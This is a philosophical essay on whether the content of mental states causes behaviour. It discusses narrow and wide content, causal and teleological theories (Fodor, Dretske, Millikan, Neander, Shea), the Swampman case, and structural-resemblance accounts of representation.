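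Some philosophers reply that a correlation may be enough. In Nora's surroundings, the relevant kind of brain state accompanies beliefs about water so reliably that if she had not believed there was water in front of her, she would not have reached. On some theories of causation, the truth of that conditional makes her belief's content causally relevant. But a similar conditional is true of the vending machine. Nearly everything of the right size and weight that goes into it is a genuine quarter, so if Gus had not put in a genuine quarter, he probably would not have got a drink. Most people would still deny that the coin's origin in the mint was causally relevant. A defender of this reply has to accept that it was or find a difference between the two cases.

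Bogdan has a different doubt about Fodor's picture. When he hears a conversation, he acts on what is new or important to him, which depends on his memories and plans as well as on what the words are about. The same information might not have moved him to act on another day. He concludes that the properties that make a state *about* something are rarely the same as those that make it cause action. His example shows that content alone is seldom enough to produce an action, but it hardly shows that content is irrelevant. Being told a second time that there is water on the table may have no effect on Nora, but the first time it mattered that she heard "water" and not "gin".

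### Narrow content

Fodor accepted that Oscar1 and Oscar2 have thoughts with different truth conditions. But he thought that psychology should classify mental states by their causal powers, and by that standard he saw no difference between the twins. He therefore looked for a kind of content that they share, called *narrow* content because it depends only on what is inside the thinker. *Wide* content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. If Nora's belief also has narrow content, and that content helps to move her arm, then O'Brien's claim that the brain does not determine content is false of the content that matters for explaining how her belief causes behavior.

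Putnam had already drawn a similar distinction between psychological states. Being jealous of someone, in the ordinary sense, is a wide state because it requires that person to exist. A psychology limited to narrow states would have to redefine jealousy so that people could be jealous of their own hallucinations. Putnam thought that three centuries of failure by such psychologies were strong evidence against the project.

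O'Brien describes two leading proposals about what narrow content is. Fodor suggested that it is a function from contexts to truth conditions, which means a rule that gives the condition under which a thought is true once we know where the thinker is. For the thought that the glass holds water, the rule gives these results:

- on Earth, the thought is true if the glass holds H2O;
- on Twin Earth, the thought is true if the glass holds XYZ.

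Similarly, anyone can use the sentence "I am thirsty" with the same meaning, but whether it is true depends on who says it. The other proposal, from Ned Block and Brian Loar, is that narrow content is a "short-armed" functional role, meaning the part a state plays in causing other states and bodily movements, leaving out anything beyond the body.

The main objection, which O'Brien quotes from Uriah Kriegel, is that narrow content of either kind is not really content. Someone who thinks of an apple is thinking of a fruit, not of a function or a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental causation makes a similar point about coins. A quarter and a perfect counterfeit have the same size, weight and metal, but it would be odd to call these properties their "narrow value", since the counterfeit is worth nothing.

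I think the objection is harder on functional roles than on Fodor's functions.

Fodor's function gives a truth condition once we add the thinker's location, whereas a role in moving muscles is not obviously true or false of anything. But the function alone is neither true nor false, so narrow content does not meet the definition of content as the condition under which a representation is correct.

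The 2002 dissertation rejects Fodor's combination of wide and narrow content and argues that all content is narrow. On this view, Oscar1 and Oscar2 believe the same proposition, which is true or false only relative to a person, place or time. This restores a truth condition of a kind, but it weakens the link between sharing a content and agreeing, because one Oscar can be right while the other is wrong.

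The causal argument for narrow content also has a gap. Showing that a kind of content is intrinsic to the brain removes one reason for thinking that it has no effects, but does not show that it has any. The greyness of the stone, for example, is intrinsic to it but did not help to break the window. O'Brien tries to avoid choosing between wide and narrow content by looking for a relation to the world that the structure of a brain state can itself sustain.

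### Describing behaviour widely

Another response is to reconsider what a belief is supposed to explain. Nora's reach for the glass is both a forward movement of her arm and an attempt to get water. Her duplicate on Twin Earth makes the same movement, but is trying to get XYZ. Perhaps the electrical properties of Nora's brain state explain why her arm moved forward, and its content explains why the movement was an attempt to get water. On this view, wide content explains behaviour described widely, and O'Brien's claim that only intrinsic properties matter is true only of bodily movements.

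The connection may be too easy to make. The movement counts as an attempt to get water because a belief and a desire about water caused it. Similarly, the genuineness of Gus's coin explains why his purchase was honest, but not why the drink came out. Anyone who suspects that content has no causal role will say that the intrinsic properties of Nora's brain produced the movement, and that we then described it by reference to her belief. O'Brien adds that many philosophers, including Fodor, think that describing behaviour this way conflicts sharply with scientific practice, particularly in neuroscience.

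Burge and others appeal to scientific practice to argue that content is causally relevant. They argue that we learn what causal relevance is from our best causal explanations, and that psychologists constantly explain behaviour by what people believe and want, so we should doubt any theory of causation that implies those explanations are all mistaken. This is a reasonable argument that content *is* relevant, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, it does not explain *how* a relational property could be relevant. It also infers what causes an event from what explains it, and someone could accept that content explains behaviour while denying that it causes any.

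### Explaining without causing

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit take roughly this last position. They distinguish properties that are causally *efficacious*, which produce an effect, from properties that are causally *relevant* in a weaker sense, which help to explain it. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. The particular molecules that struck the flask at that spot cracked it. But the boiling also helps to explain the crack, because it made it almost certain that some molecules or other would strike the flask hard enough. Similarly, given Nora's thirst, her belief that there was water within reach may have made it almost certain that some brain state or other would move her arm towards the glass.

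On this view, O'Brien's claim that mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content is false if it means that content itself causes behaviour. A weaker claim remains, and it may be all that everyday explanation needs. Other philosophers reject O'Brien's claim more thoroughly, and O'Brien mentions Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism as one example.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* also argues that reasons can explain what someone does without causing it. In its example, a person is about to cycle to a friend's house when their spouse asks them to post a letter. Asked later why they posted it, the person might mention the trip, although they were moved by the spouse's request and the wish to do a favour. But the spouse would not have asked unless the person was going out, so the trip helped lead to the letter being posted. The example therefore does not clearly separate explaining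 from causing.

The usual objection to Jackson and Pettit is that their view amounts to *epiphenomenalism*, on which mental properties have no effects. They can reply that nobody calls the boiling of the water epiphenomenal, even though the individual molecules broke the flask. But the comparison fits wide content less well than it fits pain. Whether the water is boiling depends on what happens inside the flask, while what Nora's belief is about depends partly on her surroundings. A flask of boiling alcohol might have cracked too, which suggests that the boiling mattered and the kind of liquid did not. By the same reasoning, Nora's duplicate reaches for her glass just as reliably without any belief about H2O, so perhaps only what she and Nora share explains the movement.

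Wide content is better at explaining how behaviour fits its surroundings. If Nora's brother moves the glass to the left, she will reach to the left, using different muscles, and we can predict this from her wanting the water and seeing where it is. A list of her muscle movements would leave out what they have in common, that each would bring her hand to the water. Explanation alone would not have satisfied Dretske, who looked for a causal role for meaning in the history of how an internal state comes to control behaviour.

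## Content fixed by causes, function and history

Dretske wanted one theory to explain both how a state comes to be about something and how its being about that thing affects behaviour. He started from causation, as many philosophers have since the 1970s. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* shows why. Someone has a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, so resemblance can't be what makes it a photograph of Judy. It seems to be a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

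The simplest causal theory applies this idea to the mind by holding that a mental state represents whatever causes states of its type. If dogs cause a certain pattern of firing in Nora's brain, that pattern represents dogs. The theory is attractive because it explains content only in terms of causes. An account of original content that used words such as "means" or "about" would assume what it was supposed to explain.

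### The disjunction problem

We can call this pattern Nora's dog state. At dusk she passes a horse lying in a field, and in the poor light it triggers the same pattern. Intuitively, she has mistaken the horse for a dog. But on the simplest theory, her state represents whatever causes it, and its causes now include horses at dusk. So the state represents the presence of either a dog or a horse at dusk, and Nora is right because there is a horse. The same reasoning applies to anything else she takes for a dog, so she can never be wrong.

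Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the content becomes a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". This is a serious problem for the theory because a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent at all.

Some unwanted causes involve no mistake. If someone asks Nora what kind of animal is named "Fido", she may think of a dog, but her dog state is not about the question. An electrode in the right place could also produce the pattern. Whenever Nora sees a dog, the dog causes an image on her retina, which causes the pattern. The theory must therefore also explain why her state is about the dog and not the image. Philosophers call this the problem of *distal* content, meaning content about things at a distance from the senses.

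One repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions. In good light and at close range, Nora does not take horses for dogs. But the question about Fido works in daylight too, and there are retinal images even in ideal conditions. Fodor also asked why the state's meaning in good light should settle its meaning at dusk. Someone could equally propose that it means *dog* by day and *dog or horse* at dusk. To rule this out, the theory needs a reason to favour daylight that does not already assume what the state means.

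### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares the causes with each other. Horses set off Nora's dog state only because dogs do. If dogs did not, a horse that happened to look like one would not either. But dogs would still set it off even if horses never did. The dependence runs one way, so Fodor called it *asymmetric*. In words, a type of state means *dog* if it meets three conditions:

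1. it is a law that dogs cause states of this type;
2. anything else that causes them does so only because dogs do, while dogs do not depend on these other causes in the same way;
3. the dependence holds at a given time, and does not consist in one connection having earlier given rise to the other.

The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food made it salivate first, but salivating is not a thought about food.

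The theory gives the right result for the horse and for the question about Fido, but the electrode is harder. Nora's dog state is a set of chemical events in her brain, and an electrode could produce those events whether or not dogs ever did. The second condition then fails for her dog state, and it would fail for almost any other brain state. Fodor could reply that electrodes are the wrong sort of cause and that only causes like the horse matter, but he would then have to explain what makes the horse the right sort. The natural answer is that Nora takes the horse *for a dog*, but this uses the content of her state to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain the content.

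### What a state is for

A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either. In a thermometer, a change in pressure that moves the mercury produces a wrong temperature reading rather than a correct pressure reading, because the column's function determines which of its causes it measures.

Thermometers get their functions from the people who make and use them, so their content is derived. A theory of original content needs functions that do not come from anyone's purposes, and biology seems to supply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the usual account, on which a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors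 survive. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a state could have the function of occurring when there is a dog and still sometimes occur when there is only a horse.

Dretske's version begins with a relation he calls *indication*. A state indicates a condition if, given the state and the background circumstances, the probability that the condition holds is one. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels began to ring doorbells too, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate this. Because indication requires a probability of one, a state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold. For Dretske, a state *represents* a condition if it has the function of indicating it, and it can misrepresent because it can fail to perform that function.

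He saw a difficulty in certain ocean bacteria that oxygen harms. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen, which kills them. The tiny magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but represent correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. It is hard to choose between these functions, because the magnets helped the bacteria to avoid oxygen *by* responding to the field.

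In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature represents something distant only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. Its state then has no fixed list of nearer signals to be about instead. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is always finite. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for content in general, but still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

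### Frogs, kimu and a machine on a track

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains what a state means by looking at what uses it, which she calls the state's consumer. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. One consumer of its visual state is the system that catches prey, and this system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. So on Millikan's theory the state means that frog food is there. The state need not have been a perfect sign of food, as long as it was right often enough for frogs to benefit.

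Karen Neander looks instead at what produces the state. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutrition, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, and on Neander's theory that is what the state represents. The frog also responds to images on its retina, but selection favoured this response as a means of responding to the thing in front of the frog, not the other way round, so Neander excludes the image from the content. If the frog snaps at a small dark piece of card moving past it, Millikan's theory implies that the frog has misrepresented the card as food, while Neander's implies that its visual state was correct.

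Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu as an objection to Millikan's approach. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see something red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Pietroski points out that if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk over to it. Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state can represent a property that does not cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could not think that there is food ahead, because it cannot see that something is nutritious.

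Neander's theory describes the kimu more naturally, as creatures that see red. But she offers it only for perception, and it could not easily cover every thought, since thoughts about tomorrow, for example, are not caused by tomorrow.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) considers both what a state achieves and how it achieves it. He illustrates his theory with a simple machine that moves along a line with a charging point at one position. One internal register correlates with the machine's distance from the start of the line. The machine subtracts this number from a stored setting, and the result correlates with its remaining distance to the charger. This result controls the speed of its wheels, so the machine ends up at the charger wherever it starts from, and returns if someone pushes it away.

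For Shea, reaching the charger is a *task function* of the machine because it meets two conditions. The machine gets there robustly, meaning from many starting points and despite interference, and its having reached the charger in the past helps to explain why it is still running and still goes there. In organisms, three processes can stabilise an outcome in this way: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual alive. Content then comes from the relations the system exploits to perform its task functions. These may be correlations, as in the machine, or correspondences between the structure of internal states and that of the world. The machine reaches the charger because its second register correctly represents the remaining distance. If electrical noise disturbs the first register and the machine stops short, it stops because it has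 misrepresented where it is.

Shea differs from Millikan mainly in requiring such a relation between the state and the world on the input side. He argues that without one, attributing content to a state mostly classifies it by the behaviour it has produced. That comes close to saying that morphine causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. With the relation, the content helps to explain *how* the system succeeds.

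Theories of this kind may imply that too many things have representations. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, argue that theories based on information and biological function have this problem unless they also restrict the role that the vehicle plays. Even with such a restriction, they find neural-style representations in mindless things such as plants, and conclude that we still need an account of what is special about mental representations. Shea accepts that his theory applies to a thermostat slightly more sophisticated than usual, but thinks that describing its contents adds little to a plain causal description. This is a reasonable position if representation comes in more and less interesting forms, but it means that having content, in Shea's sense, is far from sufficient for having a mind.

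Functional theories also explain how Nora and her brother can share a content. Their dog states may involve different neurons and still have the same function, and whether either state is correct depends on whether there is a dog. These theories work best for things like food and predators, which affect whether a creature survives. They are much less promising for Pythagoras' theorem, or for unicorns, which have never caused or benefited anything. Defenders usually hope to build such contents out of simpler ones. The idea of a unicorn, for example, might combine the ideas of a horse and a horn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, the weightiest objection to them comes from our more sophisticated concepts, but no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how we think about democracy or quarks.

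### Triggering and structuring causes

In answering the dual-role problem, Dretske accepts that when Nora reaches for the glass, the physical properties of her brain state are what set her arm moving, just as the physical properties of the soprano's voice break a glass. But he thinks there is a second causal question to ask.

When someone flicks a switch and the kitchen light comes on, the flick is the *triggering cause*, because it sets the process off now. It does not explain why this switch works the kitchen light and not the hall light. The electrician's work years ago explains that. This work is a *structuring cause*, because it explains why the system is arranged so that this trigger has this result. Dretske claims that content is a structuring cause of behaviour.

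Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, explains the idea with a learner in a barn, whose case can be set out in stages.

1. A certain brain pattern occurs in the learner when there is a cow in the stall, and sometimes when there is a horse. So it indicates only that there is a cow or a horse.
2. At first the pattern does not reliably lead to any particular action. The learner sometimes fetches a milking stool and sometimes a saddle.
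3. When the animal is a cow, fetching the stool succeeds, and the success strengthens the connection between the pattern and fetching the stool. When the animal is a horse, fetching the stool achieves nothing, and the connection gets no stronger.
4. After enough successes, the pattern regularly sends the learner for the stool. It has acquired the function of indicating cows, and so it now represents a cow.

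Suppose a horse then sets off the pattern one dark morning, and the learner comes back with a stool. This is a mistake, although the same pattern in response to the same horse would not have been one before the learning. The horse does not become part of the content, because horses did not make fetching the stool successful. This also helps with Fodor's objection that if the horse had appeared just before the end of the training, it would have set off the pattern then too, so the training might equally have taught the learner to recognise *cow or horse*. On Rupert's version, the content depends on which animals led to success, not on which ones would have set off the pattern.

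The learner crossed the barn that morning because of the pattern's physical properties. But the pattern led the learner to fetch a stool rather than a saddle because it had occurred with cows when fetching the stool worked. A second learner might have the same pattern but train at a riding stable, where fetching the saddle works. The pattern would then come to represent horses and lead this learner to fetch a saddle. The two patterns could be exactly alike in themselves and still lead to different actions, because past relations to different animals have connected them to different movements.

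Engineers build a vending machine to accept discs of a certain size and weight because genuine quarters have that size and weight. The fact that quarters are money is therefore a structuring cause of the machine's behaviour. Dretske thinks that content is a structuring cause of behaviour in a similar way, with learning in place of the engineer.

Dretske does not extend this answer to instincts. Natural selection may explain why there are frogs with a certain wiring, but on his view it doesn't explain an individual frog's behaviour in the way that the frog's own learning can. Shea's account covers both learning and natural selection, and he cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that selection also fits Dretske's scheme of explanation. The restriction matters less for Nora, who presumably learned what to do about glasses of water, but it leaves Dretske unable to explain much animal behaviour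 by the content of the animal's representations.

### Whether content can act now

The value of quarters explains why the vending machine accepts discs like this one, but it doesn't help this particular coin operate the machine. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a widespread complaint that Dretske's answer has a similar limit. Dretske explained why a *type* of state causes one type of movement and not another, but his critics wanted to know how content contributes each time a particular state causes a particular movement. Corbí and Prades (1995), in *Mental Contents in a World of Causes*, argue that content can be a triggering cause as well as a structuring one.

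Dretske has a partial reply, because he takes behaviour to be the whole process in which an internal state causes a bodily movement. If someone else lifts Nora's arm, her arm moves but she has not reached for anything. Explaining her behaviour therefore means explaining why a state inside her causes the movement, which is what a structuring cause does. Her seeing the glass explains why the process started at noon. On this view, content explains the behaviour, and the critics are wrong to expect it to explain the movement.

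*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* goes further and argues that extending Dretske's treatment of behaviour to intentional states can give their content a role in each particular case. One might, for example, count the history of a belief as part of the belief, as Dretske counts the inner cause as part of the behaviour. But the present brain state would still be the part of the belief that moved Nora's arm, so this extension would not satisfy someone who wanted the content itself to move it.

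The explanation may also be circular. As Rupert describes the barn case, coming to mean *cow* is just the process in which the pattern becomes connected to fetching the stool. If so, its meaning *cow* cannot have caused the connection. The cause was the pattern's earlier relation to cows, which existed before the pattern represented anything. Dretske can accept this and say that the content explains what the learner does *after* the training. Saying that the pattern now means *cow* would then be short for saying that it has its present effects because of its past relation to cows. That would be a real explanation, although the content would summarize the causes rather than be a further cause.

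O'Brien objects that causal relations between the world and an inner state, whether past or present, do not explain how the state can guide behaviour. He uses Dretske's own example of a thermostat, in which a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. Dretske says that the manufacturer uses the strip because of what it indicates about the temperature. O'Brien replies that the strip can control the furnace because its *curve* matches the temperature. If the strip warmed and cooled without bending, the temperature would still affect it, but it would not control the furnace. And if its curve matched the temperature without the temperature being the cause, the furnace would still come on at the right times.

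Dretske can answer both points. In a strip that does not bend, the strip's warmth, rather than its shape, indicates the temperature of the room, so O'Brien has changed which state is the vehicle. On the second point, indication doesn't require the condition to cause the state. A reliable correlation can be enough, provided that it is not a coincidence. But O'Brien is right that the past relation does not give the strip its power to close a circuit. The manufacturer had to find something that already had that power, and learning likewise has to work with whatever physical properties brain states have. The history Dretske appeals to explains why a state is in a position to use its powers, but not why it has them.

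Shea claims less for content than Dretske does. He argues that content helps to explain behaviour, but stays neutral on whether it is causally efficacious in Jackson and Pettit's sense. He warns against dismissing that possibility too quickly, because the argument that the vehicle alone causes behaviour would, like Kim's exclusion argument, also count against neural firing being a cause. But he acknowledges that content raises a further difficulty because it depends partly on the past, and someone could accept that neural firing is a cause without accepting that history is.

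### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that shows how much these theories depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But this Swampman's parts have no history of selection, and he has never learned anything. If content depends on selection or learning, he has no beliefs when he first appears, and nothing he thinks is true or false. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

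Some of Swampman's apparent thoughts would differ from Davidson's in any case. He cannot remember Davidson's childhood, because he never had a childhood, and he is wrong if he thinks that Davidson's house is his. Simpler cases, such as seeing a red flower, are harder. Presumably his brain does whatever Davidson's would have done. If conscious experience depends only on the present state of the brain, it will seem to him that he is seeing something red, and that seems to be a state with content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by holding that consciousness also depends on content that comes from history, so that Swampman would not be conscious either. This position is consistent, but it defends the theory against the intuition that Swampman has thoughts by rejecting a second intuition, that he is conscious.

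Millikan answers that our intuitions about Swampman are not good evidence. According to *What really lives in the swamp?*, she thinks science needs *real kinds*, whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about some of them by studying others. XYZ looks like water but is not water. Swampman resembles a human being only by chance, so he does not belong to the species, and on the same grounds his states are not representations. Dretske makes a similar point about a car. If a storm in a junkyard happened to produce a copy of his old Toyota Tercel with a fuel gauge that did not respond to the fuel, the gauge would not be broken, because nobody and nothing had designed it to measure fuel, though we might say it was broken.

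*What really lives in the swamp?* accepts that Swampman is not a counterexample, but suggests another use for him. Researchers can test whether a brain area contributes to a task by removing or disabling it and seeing whether the animal still performs the task equally well. A thought experiment can test an explanation in the same way, by leaving out one feature and asking whether the explanation still succeeds. So we can ask whether cognitive scientists' explanations of Davidson's behaviour would work just as well if he had no history. If they would, that is a reason to doubt that history is part of what "representation" means in those explanations. The argument doesn't need to assume that Swampman has any representations, and it meets Millikan's objection because it starts from actual explanations of real people.

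Shea replies that something *would* be missing from the explanations. He imagines two monkeys that appear in a swamp by chance. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea argues that neither is succeeding or failing at first, because nothing yet makes getting grapes the point of reaching. Once they have been alive for a while, eating grapes helps to explain why the first monkey is still there and still reaches as it does. Nothing similar is true of the second monkey's way of reaching. The first monkey's reaching can then count as a success that content can explain.

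On Shea's theory, Swampman's internal states have no content when he appears but soon begin to acquire it. Shea takes standard theories based on evolutionary functions to imply that the states of a creature without ancestors would never have content, however long it lived and learned. His conclusion is easier to accept, but it does not remove the causal puzzle. Suppose that Swampman reaches for a glass of water in his first second of life, and again a week later, after many drinks. On Shea's theory, only the second reach involves a representation of water, yet the same brain mechanism could move his arm in the same way both times.

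## Content carried by a state's own structure

Swampman's brain has a structure even though it has no history. If content depended on structure, his brain states could have content in his first second of life, and that content might help to move his arm. Maps make this idea attractive. Someone planning a journey from Paris to Berlin can use the gap between their dots on a map to work out how far apart the cities are. The gap is a physical feature of the paper, but it also represents the distance between the cities, and the map is wrong if the gap is too small. So a single feature seems both to guide the traveller and to carry content.

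The comparison with maps is old. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey claimed in a paper published in 1931, after his death, that beliefs are maps by which we steer (Artiga 2026, *Understanding Structural Representations*).

### What a map shares with a place

A map need not look much like the place it represents. O'Brien distinguishes *first-order* resemblance, which means sharing properties, from *second-order* resemblance, in which relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they represent. A painting of a tomato may share the tomato's red color. Nothing in Nora's brain turns red when she sees a tomato, but second-order resemblance doesn't require a shared color.

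Artiga gives a formal definition. Take a set of vehicles with a relation V among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H. The two sets correspond in structure if there is a function *f* that matches each vehicle with a thing, leaves no thing out, and meets this condition for every pair of vehicles:

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

On an underground map, for example, the vehicles are dots. The relation V holds between dots that are neighbours on a printed line, and H holds between stations that are consecutive stops. Two dots are neighbours exactly when trains run directly between their stations, even if every distance on the map is wrong.

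Rats may have something similar. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places are strongly connected and tend to be active together (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Their pattern of activity matches the layout of the places, so the cells need not be next to each other in the brain. In several models of route planning, the network runs "offline" and uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

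### A sign needs a user

Resemblance alone does not make one thing represent another. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. A painting of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke as much as he resembles it, but he does not represent the painting. Cars from the same assembly line are very alike without being pictures of each other.

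O'Brien answers these objections with an analysis of signs that he takes from Peirce. On Peirce's account, representing involves a vehicle, an object, and an *interpretant*, a further sign that the vehicle produces in somebody's mind. If Nora looks at the dot labelled "Berlin", the dot is the vehicle, the city is the object, and her resulting thought of the city is the interpretant. Barbara von Eckardt, a philosopher of cognitive science, adapts this analysis and adds that the mental effect has to bring Nora into an appropriate relation to the object. The map might remind her to buy paper, but that doesn't make it a map of paper. O'Brien takes the appropriate relation to be that she thinks about the object.

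The Duke does not represent the painting, then, because he does not have this role for anyone. A map in a locked drawer is not about anything either, which is a less welcome consequence. O'Brien accepts this and says that such a map has only the capacity to make people think of a place.

The analysis has to change before it can apply to Nora's own mental states. If her brain state were about the glass only because it caused another thought about the glass, that thought would have to cause a further one, and so on without end. O'Brien therefore replaces the interpretant with a change in what the thinker is disposed to do. Nora's state is about the glass partly because it disposes her to respond selectively to the glass, by reaching for it or telling her brother where it is. Presumably we can describe such dispositions without mentioning representation, and if so, the regress stops.

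### Why O'Brien chooses resemblance

O'Brien argues that only resemblance can explain these dispositions. With a step that he adds in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, his argument runs as follows.

1. A brain state represents something by disposing the thinker to respond selectively to that thing.
2. So a theory of content must explain how a relation between the state and the thing enables the state to produce this disposition.
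3. Peirce found three relations between public signs and their objects: convention, as with words; causation, as with smoke and fire; and resemblance, as with portraits.
4. Convention cannot be what gives brain states their content. To use a convention, someone has to apply a rule, and applying a rule already takes mental representation.
5. Causation does not explain the disposition, as O'Brien argued with his thermostat strip that warms without bending.
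6. Resemblance does explain it, because the strip's curve mirrors the temperature and can switch on the furnace when the room is cold.
7. So if content affects behaviour, resemblance must be what grounds content.

The argument works by elimination, considering the relations one at a time, but functional theories like Shea's combine them, appealing to correlations or correspondences that a system uses to do something useful. O'Brien's disagreement with Dretske may also be smaller than it looks. O'Brien says that if indication can rest on correlation without causation, Dretske's theory becomes close to a resemblance theory. One could equally say that O'Brien's theory is close to Dretske's, at least for devices as simple as a thermostat.

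### Koch's reply

In *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, Koch argues that if O'Brien is right about dispositions, they already reconcile content with causation by the brain without resemblance, which is "only indirectly relevant". She suggests treating a disposition as the property of having some other property that would cause a certain response to a certain stimulus. A brain can have such a property in itself. The property also seems relational enough to count as content, because when the stimulus occurs, the brain responds with behaviour directed at something outside it.

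O'Brien replies that if dispositions fixed content, content would be a product of them and so could not help produce them. This is roughly Dennett's view, on which content does not cause behaviour at all. We would also still have to explain how a vehicle gives rise to a disposition. The Mona Lisa makes people think of a dark-haired woman with an enigmatic smile partly because it resembles such a woman. O'Brien thinks the effects of brain states need the same kind of explanation.

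Koch also suggests that resemblance might undermine the problem instead of solving it. Whether Nora is taller than her brother depends on both their heights and nothing else. Similarly, the pattern of relations among a brain's states depends only on those states taken together. If content consists in such patterns, the brain does determine content, and one of the three claims that generated O'Brien's problem is false. The remaining puzzle would be how a representation comes to apply to a particular target. But the brain determines only the pattern, and whether that pattern mirrors the kitchen also depends on the kitchen.

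### Resemblance is cheap

A more basic worry is that structural resemblance is too easy to find. The mathematician Newman raised it in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things can be organised to have a given structure, as long as there are the right number of them.

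One of his examples is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. Four dots in a ring, with a line between neighbours, make an accurate map of this society. Now suppose Nora's table has a glass, a spoon, a lemon and a key on it. We can define a relation that holds between the glass and the spoon, the spoon and the lemon, the lemon and the key, and the key and the glass, and between no other pair. The same ring of dots is then an accurate map of the table, but we learn from it only that there are four things on the table.

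Newman argued that even if a list of pairs is not itself a real relation, we can usually find a real relation that connects the same things. On Nora's table, for instance, "exactly one of the two is metal" holds between just the pairs we listed. This relation is trivial, but we did not make it up. To exclude it, we would need a way to tell important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do this if all we know about a relation is which things it connects. He concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation that we can identify independently.

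With an ordinary map, we can say which relation we mean, but nothing in the dots themselves determines it. The ring could equally represent four stations on a circular railway or the four seasons, since each season also comes next to two others. Even if we know that the dots stand for stations, we can turn the ring or flip it over, so eight ways of matching dots to stations preserve which ones are neighbours.

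O'Brien answers that the user's dispositions determine the domain. A thermostat controls a furnace in response to the room's temperature, so its curves represent temperatures rather than some other series with the same order. He thinks resemblance then determines which temperature each curve represents.

However, this last claim seems wrong. Suppose we match every curve with a temperature one degree higher than before. The relations of warmer and cooler, and the size of each difference, stay the same. A particular curve presumably stands for 18 degrees and not 19 because the strip takes on that curve when the room is at 18 degrees, which is the sort of correlation Dretske relied on.

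O'Brien's answer is also hard to reconcile with his reply to Koch. If content cannot help produce the dispositions that fix it, and dispositions fix the domain, then a state's being about temperature cannot help produce those dispositions. At most, its being about one temperature rather than another could help produce them. In Nora's case, the structure of her state might explain why she reaches left rather than right, but the state's being about her kitchen, rather than another room with the same layout, would not help explain this.

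### Structure that a system exploits

Many defenders of structural accounts accept that structural resemblance is everywhere and say that it can give rise to content only when a system exploits it. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this into two requirements. The first is that the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its vehicles. Neurons might differ in colour, and someone could match their shades to something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. The second is that the match must help to explain the system's success. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

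With these requirements, we can tell important relations from trivial ones, which Newman could not do from structure alone. If Nora uses the ring of dots to decide where to change trains, its match with the railway, not its match with the seasons, explains why she arrives.

The requirements may still be too weak. Artiga describes a cricket with a cell in its hearing organ that switches on when a hunting bat emits ultrasound. The cell fires faster when the sound's frequency is higher, and the cricket escapes because of this correspondence. So on a loose definition, a simple on-off detector counts as a structural representation, although defenders introduced the idea partly to distinguish representations from detectors. A stricter definition requires the system to use the relations between its vehicles, as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map. The cricket only uses each state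 of the cell separately, so the cell does not meet the stricter definition.

O'Brien's thermostat also seems to fail this test. The strip closes the circuit when it reaches a certain curvature, and the device never compares one curvature with another. The rat is a better example for his purposes if the models of route planning are right, because planning a route then uses the connections between cells. Artiga doubts that tightening the definition will give defenders what they want, since the extra conditions may then provide the explanation.

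Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that structural similarity is causally relevant because it is the "fuel of success". They rely on an interventionist account, on which, roughly, one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. This seems right about maps. If someone redraws a map with a junction in the wrong place, a driver who relies on it will turn off in the wrong place.

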